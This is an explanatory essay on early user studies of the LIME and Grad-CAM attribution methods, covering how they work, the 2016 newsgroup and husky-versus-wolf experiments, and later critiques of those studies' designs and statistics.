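# Early user studies of LIME and Grad-CAM, and how their findings held up

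## How LIME and Grad-CAM work, and what a user study can measure

LIME and Grad-CAM are methods for explaining individual predictions of a machine-learning model. They show how much each part of the input, such as a word in a text or a patch of an image, contributed to the prediction. This kind of display is called an attribution explanation. When it is drawn over an image, it is called a heatmap (many papers say "saliency map"). Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues introduced Grad-CAM in *Grad-CAM* (2016) and presented it at a computer-vision conference in 2017.

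The inventors of LIME and Grad-CAM ran user studies and concluded that seeing what a classifier relied on helps people judge it. Later researchers tested the same claim with stricter designs and often reached a different conclusion. Much of the disagreement depends on what the displays contain and exactly what the participants had to do.

### Classifiers and shortcuts

A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "wolf" or "husky" for a photo, usually with a score for each class. Developers train it on labelled examples and hold others back for testing. The usual measure of quality is held-out accuracy, the share of these test examples that the classifier labels correctly. But developers normally split a single collection at random, so the test examples have the same quirks as the training examples.

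Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, show the problem with a toy example. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons, using images in which the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers broke the link between shape and position, because it had learned the positions and ignored the shapes. At least three rules would have passed the original test: going by shape, going by position, or counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Scores on images of the original kind could not show which rule the network had learned.

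Position is a shortcut here, also called a "spurious correlation", which is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection to the task. Shortcuts also occur in data that nobody has manipulated. Geirhos and colleagues cite a classifier that detected pneumonia on X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because some hospitals had more cases than others.

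One remedy is to test on data from somewhere else, if such data exist. Attribution explanations are meant to provide another. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a medical dataset in which the patient's ID number correlates with the diagnosis. Someone who sees only the records and the predictions will find this very hard to notice, but an explanation that lists "patient ID" among the reasons for a prediction reveals it. This works only if the explanation reflects what the model really does and the person reading it recognises the shortcut as a shortcut. Only an experiment with people can test the second condition.

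### LIME

LIME stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. "Model-agnostic" means that the method needs only outputs from the classifier. "Local" means that it explains one prediction at a time. A model that is too complicated to summarise as a whole may still behave simply near a single input.

LIME first divides the input into parts that a person can recognise, which are words in a text and patches of adjoining, similar pixels (super-pixels) in an image. A string of ones and zeros records which parts are present, with all ones for the original input. LIME then makes thousands of altered versions by deleting words or graying out patches at random, and runs the classifier on each one. The number of parts removed also varies at random, so some versions are nearly whole and others nearly empty.

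Versions close to the original count for more. If $x$ is the original and $z$ an altered version, the weight of $z$ is

$$\pi_x(z) = \exp\left(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2\right)$$

where $D$ is a measure of distance and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls off as the versions get less like the original.

Finally LIME fits a linear model $g$ to the results. A linear model gives each part a fixed number of points and adds up the points of the parts that are present. Write $f(z)$ for the classifier's score on an altered version and $z'$ for the string of ones and zeros that describes it. LIME looks for the points that make this sum as small as possible:

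$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{z,\,z'} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2$$

This is a weighted squared loss, in which each term is the squared gap between the classifier's score and the linear model's score, multiplied by the closeness weight. LIME also limits the number of parts that can get points to $K$, because people can't easily take in an explanation with hundreds of entries. Finding the best $K$ parts would take too much computation, so LIME picks them with Lasso, a form of regression that shrinks small coefficients to zero, and then sets their points by least squares.

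An invented example with two patches shows what comes out. Suppose a photo consists of a patch of snow and a patch with an animal, and the classifier gives these scores for "wolf":

| Snow | Animal | Wolf score | Linear model |
|---|---|---|---|
| present | present | 0.90 | 0.15 + 0.70 + 0.05 |
| present | grayed out | 0.85 | 0.15 + 0.70 |
| grayed out | present | 0.20 | 0.15 + 0.05 |
| grayed out | grayed out | 0.15 | 0.15 |

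A weight of 0.70 for the snow and 0.05 for the animal, plus a constant of 0.15, reproduces all four scores. The constant is the score that remains when both patches are gone; the formula in the LIME paper has no such term. Since the fit is exact, the closeness weights make no difference. With $K = 1$, LIME would show the user only the snow. A user who knows that snow doesn't make an animal a wolf would then have a reason to doubt the classifier.

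Real models rarely fit a linear explanation this well. If the classifier instead gave 0.90 when both patches are present and 0.15 in every other case, the best linear fit, with all four versions counted equally, would assign 0.375 to each patch and miss every score by about 0.19. It would also wrongly suggest that either patch helps without the other. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a faithful linear explanation may not exist where a model is strongly non-linear even close to the input. They also note that switching patches on and off can't reveal some rules, such as one that labels every sepia-toned photo "retro", because no patch is responsible for the label.

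### Grad-CAM and related heatmaps

Grad-CAM (Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping) works on convolutional neural networks, the standard image classifiers of the time, and needs access to their internals. These networks process an image through a series of layers. Each convolutional layer produces a stack of grids called channels, or feature maps. Each cell in a channel holds a number for how strongly a particular pattern is present at that place in the image. The patterns are simple in early layers and closer to whole object parts in late ones. Selvaraju and colleagues use the last convolutional layer, reasoning that it has the most meaningful patterns of any layer that still records position.

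The calculation has four steps.

1. Run the image through the network and pick a class $c$, such as "wolf". Take its raw score $y^c$, before the network converts scores into probabilities.
2. For every cell of every channel, compute the gradient of $y^c$, that is, how much the score would change if the number in that cell rose very slightly.
3. Average the gradients over each channel to get a single weight for the channel.
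4. Multiply each channel by its weight, add the channels together, and replace all negative values with zero.

In symbols, with $A^k$ for channel $k$, $A^k_{ij}$ for one of its cells, $N$ for the number of cells, $w_k$ for the channel's weight and $L^c$ for the finished heatmap:

$$w_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}} \qquad\qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Bigl(\sum_k w_k A^k\Bigr)$$

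ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one channel responds to snow and has a weight of 0.6 for "wolf", while another responds to floppy ears and has a weight of −0.1. A cell over the snow with activations of 2 and 0 gets 1.2 and lights up. A cell over the dog's head with activations of 0 and 3 gets −0.3, which becomes zero, so it stays dark. Selvaraju and colleagues drop the negative values because they want to show what supports the class, and regions with negative values probably belong to another class. The map therefore doesn't show what counted against "wolf".

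Grad-CAM's heatmap is coarse. For the networks in the original paper, it has 14 by 14 cells, so each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels of a photo 224 pixels wide. Grad-CAM is also fast, since it takes one run through the network and part of a run backwards, whereas LIME needed about ten minutes to explain one prediction of a large image network in 2016. The two methods can disagree about the same photo because LIME measures the effect of removing whole patches, while Grad-CAM uses the effect of tiny changes inside the network.

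Three related methods come up repeatedly in the user studies. *Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) introduced Guided Backpropagation, which sends a signal from the output back to individual pixels and blocks negative values on the way. The pictures are sharp, but they do not show a true gradient, and Selvaraju and colleagues point out that they look almost the same whichever class is chosen. Guided Grad-CAM enlarges the Grad-CAM map to the size of the photo and multiplies it, pixel by pixel, with the Guided Backpropagation picture, to get fine detail in the regions that matter for the chosen class. The experiment where people rated which of two networks was more reliable used this display. SmoothGrad, from the 2017 paper of the same name by Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, reduces the speckle in plain gradient maps by adding random noise to many copies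 of an image and averaging the maps.

### What participants can do with an explanation

People can judge a classifier in several ways. Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish trusting a prediction enough to act on it from trusting a model to behave sensibly once deployed. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, reviewed 97 papers with user studies and sorted what they measured into trust, understanding, usability, and the joint performance of people and AI. They also separate what participants report, such as saying they trust a model or feel they understand it, from what participants do, such as following its answers or showing on a test that they understand it. Five outcomes matter most for LIME and Grad-CAM.

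The simplest measure is stated trust, where participants mark on a scale how far they trust the model. These ratings are easy to collect but hard to interpret, because higher trust is good only if the model deserves it, and a model that relies on snow does not. It would be more useful to know whether trust rises for sound models and falls for faulty ones. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) calls this trust calibration and lists it separately from self-reported trust.

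In a model-choice task, participants see explanations from two classifiers and say which classifier is better. Researchers can score the answers if they know which classifier does better on data from a different source. But guessing is right half the time, and a participant may well choose the classifier with the tidier heatmaps without having learned anything about either one.

Researchers can also ask participants what feature the model uses, which most directly tests the claim that explanations expose shortcuts. But someone has to decide whether "the background looks bright" counts as "snow", and a participant may name the snow correctly and see nothing wrong with using it. Asking whether they would recommend deploying the model can help show whether they object to its use of snow, and it resembles the decision a developer or buyer faces. The answer will also depend on how cautious the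 participant is and on any accuracy figures they have seen.

The remaining outcome is how well participants can predict what the model will do. In a simulation task, they see a new input and say what the model will output, whether or not that output is correct. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) call this forward simulation and describe a variant in which participants say what would have to change in the input to get a different output. For the snow classifier, a good test item is a husky on snow. Participants who understand the rule will answer "wolf" even though they know it is a husky.

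Simulation tasks don't depend on anyone's opinion of the model, but their scores can be misleading if the explanation stays on the screen during the test. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) give the hypothetical example of a heatmap that merely encodes the predicted class. Participants could read every answer off it without understanding anything about the model. The researchers therefore show explanations while participants are learning and hide them during the test. Simulation scores also don't measure how people feel about a model, so some researchers collect trust ratings as well. *Explaining Model Confidence Using Counterfactuals* (2023) describes an experiment in which participants pick the case where the model will be more confident and also fill in a ten-point trust scale.

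### What to compare the explanations with

A result on any of these outcomes is hard to interpret without a comparison. The most basic comparison is with a no-explanation group, who do the same task with the same inputs and predictions but see no explanation. Suppose 60 of 100 participants name snow after looking at heatmaps. If 55 of 100 others name it from the photos and predictions alone, having noticed that every animal classified as a wolf stood on something white, the first group's result is weak evidence that the heatmaps helped.

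A study can get its baseline in two ways. In a within-subjects design, the same people go through every condition, for instance by judging the model first without explanations and then with them. In a between-subjects design, different people see each condition. Comparing people with themselves removes the differences between individuals, and *A systematic review and taxonomy of explanations in decision support* (2020) notes that between-subjects studies should typically have more participants to reach statistical significance. But by the second round of a within-subjects study, people have looked at the photos twice and had longer to think, and they may take the repeated question as a hint to change their answer. Reversing the order doesn't solve the problem, because people who have seen a heatmap can't simply forget it. Colin and colleagues assign each participant to a single condition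 for this reason.

Even a study with a separate no-explanation group can't separate the effect of an explanation's content from the effect of showing people anything at all. Any display may make people look longer at each photo or make the system seem more thorough. A placebo explanation, which looks like an explanation but carries no information about the model, controls for this. Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, took the idea from a psychology experiment at a library copier, where one request to go first came with the reason "because I have to make copies". In their study of a nutrition app, one group read that the app needed their details "because they are necessary for the algorithm", another read how the app calculates calories from age, weight and height, and a third read no explanation. For images, Colin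 and colleagues use a heatmap computed from the photo without using the classifier. If real heatmaps do no better than this one, their content hasn't helped. The placebo can matter more for some outcomes than for others, so it is useful to measure several. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) measures both how satisfied people are with an explanation and how well they then solve puzzles.

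Besides the two kinds of control group for the explanations, a study needs a sound model to compare with the faulty one. Researchers often plant a defect in a classifier so that they know the right answer, as Ribeiro and colleagues did when they trained one on photos with snow behind every wolf. But if participants see only the faulty model, a person who distrusts every model gets a perfect score. Suppose 90 of 100 participants reject the snow classifier after seeing its heatmaps, and 88 of 100 also reject a sound classifier that relies on the animal. The heatmaps have then made people suspicious of classifiers in general, and most of those who rejected the sound one wrongly believed that it relied on a shortcut. The explanation can cause this mistake, for example when a coarse Grad-CAM heatmap of a wolf extends past the animal onto the snow.

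## LIME on newsgroup posts: choosing and repairing a classifier (2016)

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on people in three experiments, two of which used text and crowd workers. The workers chose the better of two classifiers in one experiment and repaired a bad classifier by removing words in the other. Before recruiting anyone, the researchers ran similar tasks with simulated users, short programs that follow a fixed rule for reading an explanation.

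### Simulated users

The simulations used 2,000 book reviews and 2,000 DVD reviews, which classifiers labeled as positive or negative. To simulate trust in single predictions, the researchers marked a random quarter of the words as untrustworthy, as if they were leaked data. A prediction counted as untrustworthy if deleting these words changed it. The simulated user judged each prediction from an explanation of at most ten words. It discounted the untrustworthy words in the explanation and trusted the prediction if the outcome stayed the same.

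Ribeiro and colleagues scored the results with F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and is high only if the simulated user trusts most of the trustworthy predictions and few of the others. LIME scored between 92 and 97 across the classifiers and datasets. A "greedy" method, which deletes the most influential words one by one until the prediction changes and then lists them, scored between 45 and 58. Part of this gap comes from how the simulated user interpreted the explanations. The greedy method assigns no weights to its words, so the simulated user rejected every prediction whose list contained an untrustworthy word, even if the word hardly mattered.

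For the choice between two models, the researchers added ten artificial words to the reviews. In the training and validation data, each of these words appeared in 10% of the reviews of one class and 20% of the other, which made it a weak shortcut. In the test data, it appeared in 10% of both and was useless. The researchers then trained pairs of random forests (classifiers that combine decision trees, here 30) until their accuracy differed by at most 0.1% on the validation data but by at least 5% on the test data. With 320 validation reviews, a gap of at most 0.1% means both forests got the same number right, so comparing validation scores could not reveal the better one.

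The simulated user looked at explanations for a few validation reviews and marked every artificial word the explanations included. It then counted how many validation predictions depended on the marked words and chose the forest with fewer. Over 800 runs, LIME led to the right choice more often than the greedy method. A third method, which takes gradients from a smoothed approximation of the whole classifier, had done fairly well on single predictions but was only slightly better than guessing here.

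These simulated users had a list of the artificial words, so they recognised every untrustworthy word they came across and never objected to a sound one. They could also tally the consequences over hundreds of predictions without getting tired. The 800 runs therefore establish that LIME's explanations contain enough information to identify the better forest, but people might still fail to use it, because they have to decide for themselves which words look wrong.

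### Choosing between two classifiers

For the experiments with people, Ribeiro and colleagues used 20 Newsgroups, an old and widely used benchmark of posts from internet discussion groups. The task was to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. Many words and names in the collection predict the class but have nothing to do with religion. The word "Posting", which comes from the message headers, appears in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those are in the atheism class. In a 2016 podcast interview, Data Skeptic's *Trusting Machine Learning Models with LIME*, Ribeiro said that the name "Keith" appears in 12% of the atheism posts because of one busy user, and that no Keith happened to post in the Christianity group.

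The researchers trained one support vector machine, a standard type of classifier, on the original posts and another on a cleaned version, from which they had removed many of these features by hand. They then collected 819 web pages about atheism and 819 about Christianity to test how well each classifier would do on other data.

| Classifier | Accuracy on newsgroup test posts | Accuracy on new web pages |
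|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned | 88.6% | 69.0% |

The original classifier scores more than five percentage points higher on the held-out test set, but it does only slightly better than chance on the web pages. Someone choosing by held-out accuracy would therefore deploy the wrong classifier.

The participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They had basic knowledge of religion and no expertise in machine learning. Each worker saw six documents, with the text and both classifiers' explanations side by side. Each explanation had at most six words. The researchers randomised the order of the documents and the position of the two classifiers. At the end, workers chose the classifier they thought would perform better in the real world.

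The study had four settings with 100 workers each. The explanations came from either LIME or the greedy method, and the six documents were either sampled at random or chosen by an algorithm that Ribeiro and colleagues call submodular pick.

Submodular pick looks for a small set of documents whose explanations cover the words that matter most to the classifier, without showing the same words again and again. It first explains every document and puts the results in a table $W$, where $W_{ij}$ is the size of the weight of word $j$ in the explanation of document $i$. The overall importance of a word is

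$$I_j = \sqrt{\sum_i W_{ij}}$$

and the value of a set of documents is the sum of $I_j$ over all words that appear in at least one of their explanations. Finding the best set would take too long, so the algorithm adds one document at a time, always the one that increases the sum the most. This simple procedure is guaranteed to reach at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the highest possible value.

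In an invented example with four posts, every weight is 1. The explanations of posts A and B both contain "Posting" and "Host", that of C contains "Posting" and "Keith", and that of D contains "Bible" and "church". "Posting" explains three posts and gets an importance of 1.73, "Host" gets 1.41, and the other words get 1 each. The algorithm starts with A, which is worth 3.14. B would then add nothing and C would add only 1, for "Keith", so the algorithm picks D, which adds 2. A random sample of two posts could have been A and B. For the experiment, the researchers changed the procedure slightly so that it alternated between the explanations of the two classifiers.

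The share of workers who chose the cleaned classifier was as follows.

| Explanation | Random documents | Submodular pick |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 68% | 80% |
| LIME | 75% | 89% |

Workers did clearly better in all four settings than the 50% expected from guessing. How the documents were selected mattered more than the explanation method. With both explanation methods combined, submodular pick raised the share of correct choices from 71.5% to 84.5%, a difference unlikely to be due to chance with 200 workers on each side. LIME's advantage over the greedy method was smaller, 82% against 74%, and its statistical significance is borderline for samples of this size.

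The effect of the selection makes sense given how the shortcuts are distributed in the data. "Posting" is in 22% of the posts, so about 23% of random samples of six posts will not include the word. A worker may still see another suspicious word, but some workers in the random settings probably saw much less evidence of the shortcuts than others. Submodular pick favours words that influence many predictions, which in this dataset include the header words.

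### What the 89% can be compared with

Ribeiro and colleagues compare the workers' choices with the choice that accuracy alone would suggest. By that standard the workers did very well, since choosing by newsgroup score would always pick the worse classifier. The comparison is fair for a developer who would otherwise look only at the scores. The result is also more impressive because the workers knew nothing about machine learning.

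But every worker saw explanations, so the experiment couldn't measure how much the explanations helped beyond reading the posts alone. A later test of LIME on text, *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), included a baseline of examples without explanations.

I expect that people who saw only the predictions would have scored around 50% or lower, which would leave a large benefit for LIME. Ribeiro said in the Data Skeptic interview that the two classifiers mostly made the same predictions for the posts on display, but for different reasons. Where they disagreed, the original classifier would usually have been right, because it is more accurate on newsgroup posts. The predictions alone would therefore have given people little reason to prefer the cleaned classifier, and perhaps some reason to prefer the original.

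 That remains a guess, though, and a small group of extra workers would have settled it.

Ribeiro and colleagues argue that raw data would not have been enough. They cite *You Are the Only Possible Oracle* (Groce, Kulesza and colleagues, 2014), whose participants looked at many mistakes on the newsgroup data without noticing the data's serious problems. But those participants had quite a different task, which was to mark the topic a classifier had assigned to each message as right or wrong. Groce and colleagues wanted to help people find errors quickly, and they explicitly left aside what caused them. Their best selection methods produced small sets of messages in which 80% of the labels were wrong, even for a classifier that was right 80% of the time. Looking mainly at errors is a poor way to discover a shortcut like "Posting", which mostly leads to correct predictions on newsgroup data.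 Ribeiro and colleagues have better evidence from experts, since many researchers had published classifiers for this task that would not generalise, apparently without realising it.

The shortcuts were also unusually easy to dismiss, since any reader can see that "Posting", "Host" and "Re" have no connection to Christianity or atheism. Ribeiro said in the interview that the team told the workers the classifiers would have to work on web pages, which gave them another hint. A worker could choose correctly by preferring the list with more religious words, without knowing why the other classifier would fail.

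That strategy works for this pair of classifiers, the only pair in the experiment. It could fail where a useful word looks odd or a misleading word looks sensible. Ribeiro gave the example of "god" with a small "g", which looks like an odd clue but is useful because it is more common in the atheism posts. He also doubted that LIME would be as helpful for data such as genomes, where people have few intuitions about what a model should use. With 100 workers per setting, the percentages for this pair are fairly precise, but they can't be used to estimate how much the result would vary across other pairs.

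Participants had to choose one of the two classifiers, so a general distrust of classifiers would not have helped them choose correctly. But the forced choice doesn't show whether LIME would make people reject a sound classifier they saw on its own.

### Striking out words

In the other crowd-worker experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues gave people the original classifier, which had 57.3% accuracy on the web pages, and asked which words it should stop using. Each worker saw explanations of ten posts, with ten words in each explanation, and marked words for deletion. The researchers then retrained the classifier without those words. They demonstrated the same idea at a language-processing conference that year. Visitors clicked on words to cross them out, and the researchers retrained the classifier and ranked the visitors on a leader board by its accuracy on hidden data. The crowd workers had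 no such feedback and didn't know that the web pages existed.

The experiment had three rounds. Ten workers each cleaned the same starting classifier, producing ten new ones. Five workers then cleaned each of those, producing 50, and another five cleaned each of the 50, producing 250. Each worker's session took 3.6 minutes on average, so the three sessions behind each final classifier took just under 11 minutes. Together, all 310 sessions must have taken about 19 hours.

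Average accuracy on the web pages rose from 57% to about 74% with submodular pick, and rose less with random posts. The submodular pick result was also higher than the 69.0% of the classifier that the researchers had cleaned by hand. Ribeiro said in the interview that his own round of cleaning, with regular expressions (search patterns for text) and without LIME, had turned out worse than the workers'. The outcome measure is a strength of this experiment, because accuracy on data that the workers had never seen doesn't depend on anyone's feeling of trust or on how a researcher reads their answers.

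That remark is the closest thing to a comparison with another way of removing words. It describes one person's single attempt, whereas the workers had three rounds to see which words the retrained classifier used next. The experiment compared only two ways of selecting posts, with an uncleaned classifier as the baseline. The gain from 57% to 74% therefore combines the effects of LIME's explanations, the workers' judgement and the removal of influential words in general.

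The number of deletions makes this a serious gap. Workers on a path with submodular pick removed 200 words on average. Three rounds of ten posts with ten words each can display at most 300 different words, so on average they removed at least two thirds of the words they saw. With random posts, the average was 157. The workers may have carefully kept the religious words, and most of the rest may have been junk. But a program that deleted every word in the explanations might also have improved the classifier, by forcing it to rely on a wider range of weaker clues. An arm with automatic deletion, or with random deletion of the same number of displayed words, would have separated the workers' judgement from this effect.

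Ribeiro and colleagues take the agreement among workers as a sign that they were converging on similar, correct models. Of the 200 words, 174 were selected by at least half of the workers and 68 by all of them. The spread in accuracy also shrank from round to round. Some of this agreement would arise anyway, since people who delete most of the words they see will often delete the same ones. All 250 final classifiers also build on the choices of ten people, so they are far from 250 independent results.

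A different control, in which workers saw a list of how often each word occurs in each class, would have tested whether people need explanations of a classifier to find these words. "Posting" would be near the top of such a list, since 99% of the examples containing it are about atheism, and workers could have crossed out words from the list just as easily. Ribeiro conceded in the interview that exploring the data might reveal "Keith", but he argued that people would miss subtler patterns, which are much easier to notice when a model is using them. This is plausible, because a word list contains thousands of entries and an explanation narrows them down to those that affect a prediction. The experiment did not measure how much that narrowing helps.

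### Later work on correcting explanations

Other researchers have since developed the word-removal idea into a field called explanatory interactive learning, in which people correct a model's explanations and an algorithm uses the corrections to retrain the model. Early impressions could distort these corrections. People may stop checking explanations if the first few are sensible, or reject good ones if the first few are bad.

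Pesenti, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-based Interaction*, tested this with 713 participants in two experiments. Participants saw blurred photos, each with a box that supposedly marked the region where an image classifier had found a face. They had six seconds to confirm the box or drag it to the right place. The classifier was fictitious, so the researchers could decide when it made mistakes.

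In the first experiment, every participant judged 40 boxes, of which 60% were correct. For one group the share of correct boxes rose from 40% in the first half to 80% in the second, for another it fell from 80% to 40%, and for a third it stayed the same. The groups corrected the boxes almost equally well, with participants' boxes covering an average of 76%, 76% and 75% of the true face area. Early errors made people slightly less likely to accept wrong boxes on difficult photos. In the second experiment, participants believed the researchers had updated the classifier between two sessions, and average coverage was 78% in all three groups. Ratings of trust and accuracy didn't differ between the groups in either experiment.

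These results make it less likely that the order of the posts had much influence on the workers in the LIME experiment, but they only partly support the broader claim about repairing models. Participants could see where the face was, much as the newsgroup workers could see that "Host" is not a religious word, yet in the first experiment their boxes covered only 62% of the face on difficult photos, against 88% on easy ones. Pesenti and colleagues also had no real classifier to retrain, so they measured the quality of the feedback and not whether it would improve a model.

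Pesenti and colleagues describe a 2020 study by Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan in which participants who could correct a model trusted it less and thought it less accurate. Someone who has removed 60 or 70 words may well underrate the resulting classifier, even if its accuracy on new web pages has risen by 17 points.

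## Husky or wolf: showing that a classifier relies on snow (2016)

Ribeiro and colleagues used photos instead of text in their third experiment with people, and this time they also recorded what participants noticed without LIME. They built a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Participants judged it first from its predictions alone and then with LIME's explanations. After seeing the explanations, far more of them mentioned the snow and fewer trusted the classifier.

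### A classifier built to fail

The researchers wanted to recreate the kind of shortcut that arises when people collect data. They thought such shortcuts could be very hard to spot from the raw data and the predictions. So they picked 20 training photos by hand, making sure that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did.

The classifier was a logistic regression, a simple model that multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. The researchers got the features by feeding each photo into Inception, an image network that Google had already trained, and taking the numbers from its first max-pooling layer. (Max pooling shrinks a channel by keeping only the highest value in each small area.) This layer is near the start of the network, where the patterns are still simple, so the features gave the logistic regression little help in recognising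 an animal. It also had only 20 photos to learn from.

Ribeiro and colleagues then ran the classifier on 60 more photos. It predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose. This check shows, independently of LIME, that participants who named the snow were right about the classifier.

The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. Ribeiro and colleagues chose them because the task required some familiarity with spurious correlations. Each student saw ten test photos with the classifier's predictions. The researchers call the set balanced, which presumably means five wolves and five huskies. Eight predictions were correct, and the two errors hinted that the classifier relied on snow.

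| | Snow | No snow |
|---|---|---|
| Wolf | 4 photos, prediction "wolf" | 1 photo, prediction "husky" |
| Husky | 1 photo, prediction "wolf" | 4 photos, prediction "husky" |

The students said whether they trusted the algorithm to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the two animals apart. They then saw the same ten photos with LIME's explanations and answered the same questions. For the husky that the classifier misclassified as a wolf, the explanation showed patches of snow and grayed out the dog.

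Three independent evaluators read the written answers and judged whether each student mentioned snow or the background as something the classifier might be using.

### The results and the role of chance

| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 (37%) | 3 of 27 (11%) |
| Mentioned snow or background | 12 of 27 (44%) | 25 of 27 (93%) |

The table counts any mention of snow, even when it was one guess among several. Ribeiro and colleagues write that the students were speculating at first and much more certain afterwards, but give no figures for certainty.

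Students who distrusted the classifier were not always the ones who mentioned snow. Before seeing the explanations, 17 students distrusted the classifier and only 12 mentioned snow, so at least five had some other reason for their distrust, perhaps the two errors in ten photos. Afterwards, three students trusted the classifier and only two didn't mention snow, so at least one noticed the snow and still trusted the classifier.

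Ribeiro and colleagues report these counts without a significance test. McNemar's test suits this design, because the same people answered twice. It ignores everyone who gave the same answer both times and looks only at those who switched. If the switches were random, about as many people would switch in one direction as in the other, like heads and tails. With $b$ switches in the more common direction and $c$ in the other, the exact two-sided p-value is

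$$p = 2\sum_{i=0}^{c}\binom{b+c}{i}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{b+c}$$

The paper reports only the totals, not each student's pair of answers, so $b$ and $c$ are unknown, but the totals leave few possibilities. The number of students who mentioned snow rose by 13, so $b - c = 13$. Only two students did not mention snow the second time, so at most two can have mentioned it at first and then dropped it. For trust, the difference must be 7, and at most three students can have gained trust, since only three trusted the classifier at the end.

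| Students who switched against the trend | Mentioning snow | Trusting the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 to 0, p = 0.0002 | 7 to 0, p = 0.016 |
| 1 | 14 to 1, p = 0.001 | 8 to 1, p = 0.039 |
| 2 | 15 to 2, p = 0.002 | 9 to 2, p = 0.065 |
| 3 | impossible | 10 to 3, p = 0.092 |

Chance is a poor explanation for the snow result in every case. The trust result is weaker, and is not significant at the usual 0.05 level if two or three students came to trust the classifier after seeing that it relied on snow. That would be an odd reaction, so the true value is probably in one of the upper rows, but the published counts can't confirm this.

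The size of the change is also uncertain, because the study had 27 participants. An approximate 95% confidence interval for the increase in the share of students who mentioned snow runs from about 25 to 70 percentage points. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was small and call for further experiments, particularly with real machine-learning services.

### What else could have changed the answers

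A low p-value means that the answers changed by more than random switching would explain, but it doesn't identify the cause. In a within-subjects design like this one, seeing the photos a second time and answering the same questions again can also change answers.

The second look matters because students could find the shortcut from the ten photos. The rule "snow means wolf" matches all ten predictions, while the real species matches only eight. Comparing the two errors, a husky on snow and a wolf without it, was enough to work out the rule, and 12 students did so or guessed it. Some of the other 15 might have found it with more time.

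A rough calculation suggests that more time by itself would not have been enough. If the 15 remaining students had noticed the snow at the same rate as in the first round, 44%, six or seven more would have mentioned it, for a total of about 19. In fact at least 13 of the 15 mentioned it in the second round, which would happen only about once in a thousand tries at that rate. The 44% assumption is also generous, since students who had already missed the snow once were probably less likely to notice it.

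The effect of repeating the questions is harder to measure. If students took the repetition as a hint to change their answer, they could use the new pictures to choose another one. Students who had learned about spurious correlations in class could easily guess the point of the exercise, and some may have written what they thought the researchers wanted to read. The evaluators could also have had expectations, and the paper does not report whether they knew which round each answer came from.

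Students could also have mentioned snow because the display consisted of patches of snow, without understanding the classifier's rule. A simulation task would have tested whether they understood it.

Schuessler, Weiß and Sixt (2021), in *Two4Two*, list the LIME paper among studies that demonstrate a method without a baseline comparison. That is too harsh, because the newsgroup experiment on choosing a classifier compared LIME with the greedy method, though not with a no-explanation group, and in the husky experiment Ribeiro and colleagues measured what the students noticed before seeing any explanations. The husky experiment did lack a separate group that looked at the photos twice without ever seeing an explanation. Colin and colleagues add that it also had no placebo explanation. Their 2022 rerun of the test had both kinds of comparison group.

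*Two4Two* also reports how many people notice a shortcut unaided. Schuessler and colleagues generated pictures of two kinds of abstract animal made of blocks and trained a classifier on a set in which colour and rotation partly predicted the kind. Thirty participants with academic degrees then studied a grid of pictures sorted by the classifier's score. Without heatmaps, 43% identified the colour shortcut and 47% the rotation shortcut. The tasks are too different to compare directly, but the 44% who mentioned snow at the start of the husky experiment is not unusual.

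This starting figure can be read both for and against LIME. Ribeiro and colleagues made the first round fairly easy by including the two errors. If all ten photos had followed the pattern of the training data, with every wolf on snow and no husky on it, the predictions would have fitted the animal and the snow equally well. Fewer students would then have suspected the snow, and LIME might have made a bigger difference. But the experiment was supposed to recreate a problem that is very difficult to see in the raw data and predictions, and nearly half of the students saw it there.

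The fall in trust is also hard to interpret because the students judged only one classifier, and it was a bad one. Seven fewer students trusted it after seeing the explanations, which is the right direction. But without a sound classifier for comparison, the result doesn't show whether LIME helped them detect this fault or made them more suspicious in general, perhaps because the patchy pictures looked strange. Later studies with planted shortcuts included sound models for this reason. In *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) found that attribution explanations can point to a shortcut that the model does not use.

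The explanations probably caused much of the increase in students who mentioned snow. The increase was large and toward the correct answer, and the explanations showed the same feature that the students then named. A second look or a hint from the questions could still account for part of the increase, and the data can't separate these effects.

### Whether the snow explanation itself is reliable

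LIME must fill in the image patches it removes, and the choice of fill can change the explanation. *LIMEtree* (2020) examines this with the photo of the husky on snow. If LIME fills each removed patch with its average colour, the snow becomes an off-white mosaic that still looks like snow, so removing it may have little influence on the prediction. Filling the patches with black produced a different explanation of the same photo. *LIMEtree* concludes that this casts doubt on the importance of the snow in the 2016 example.

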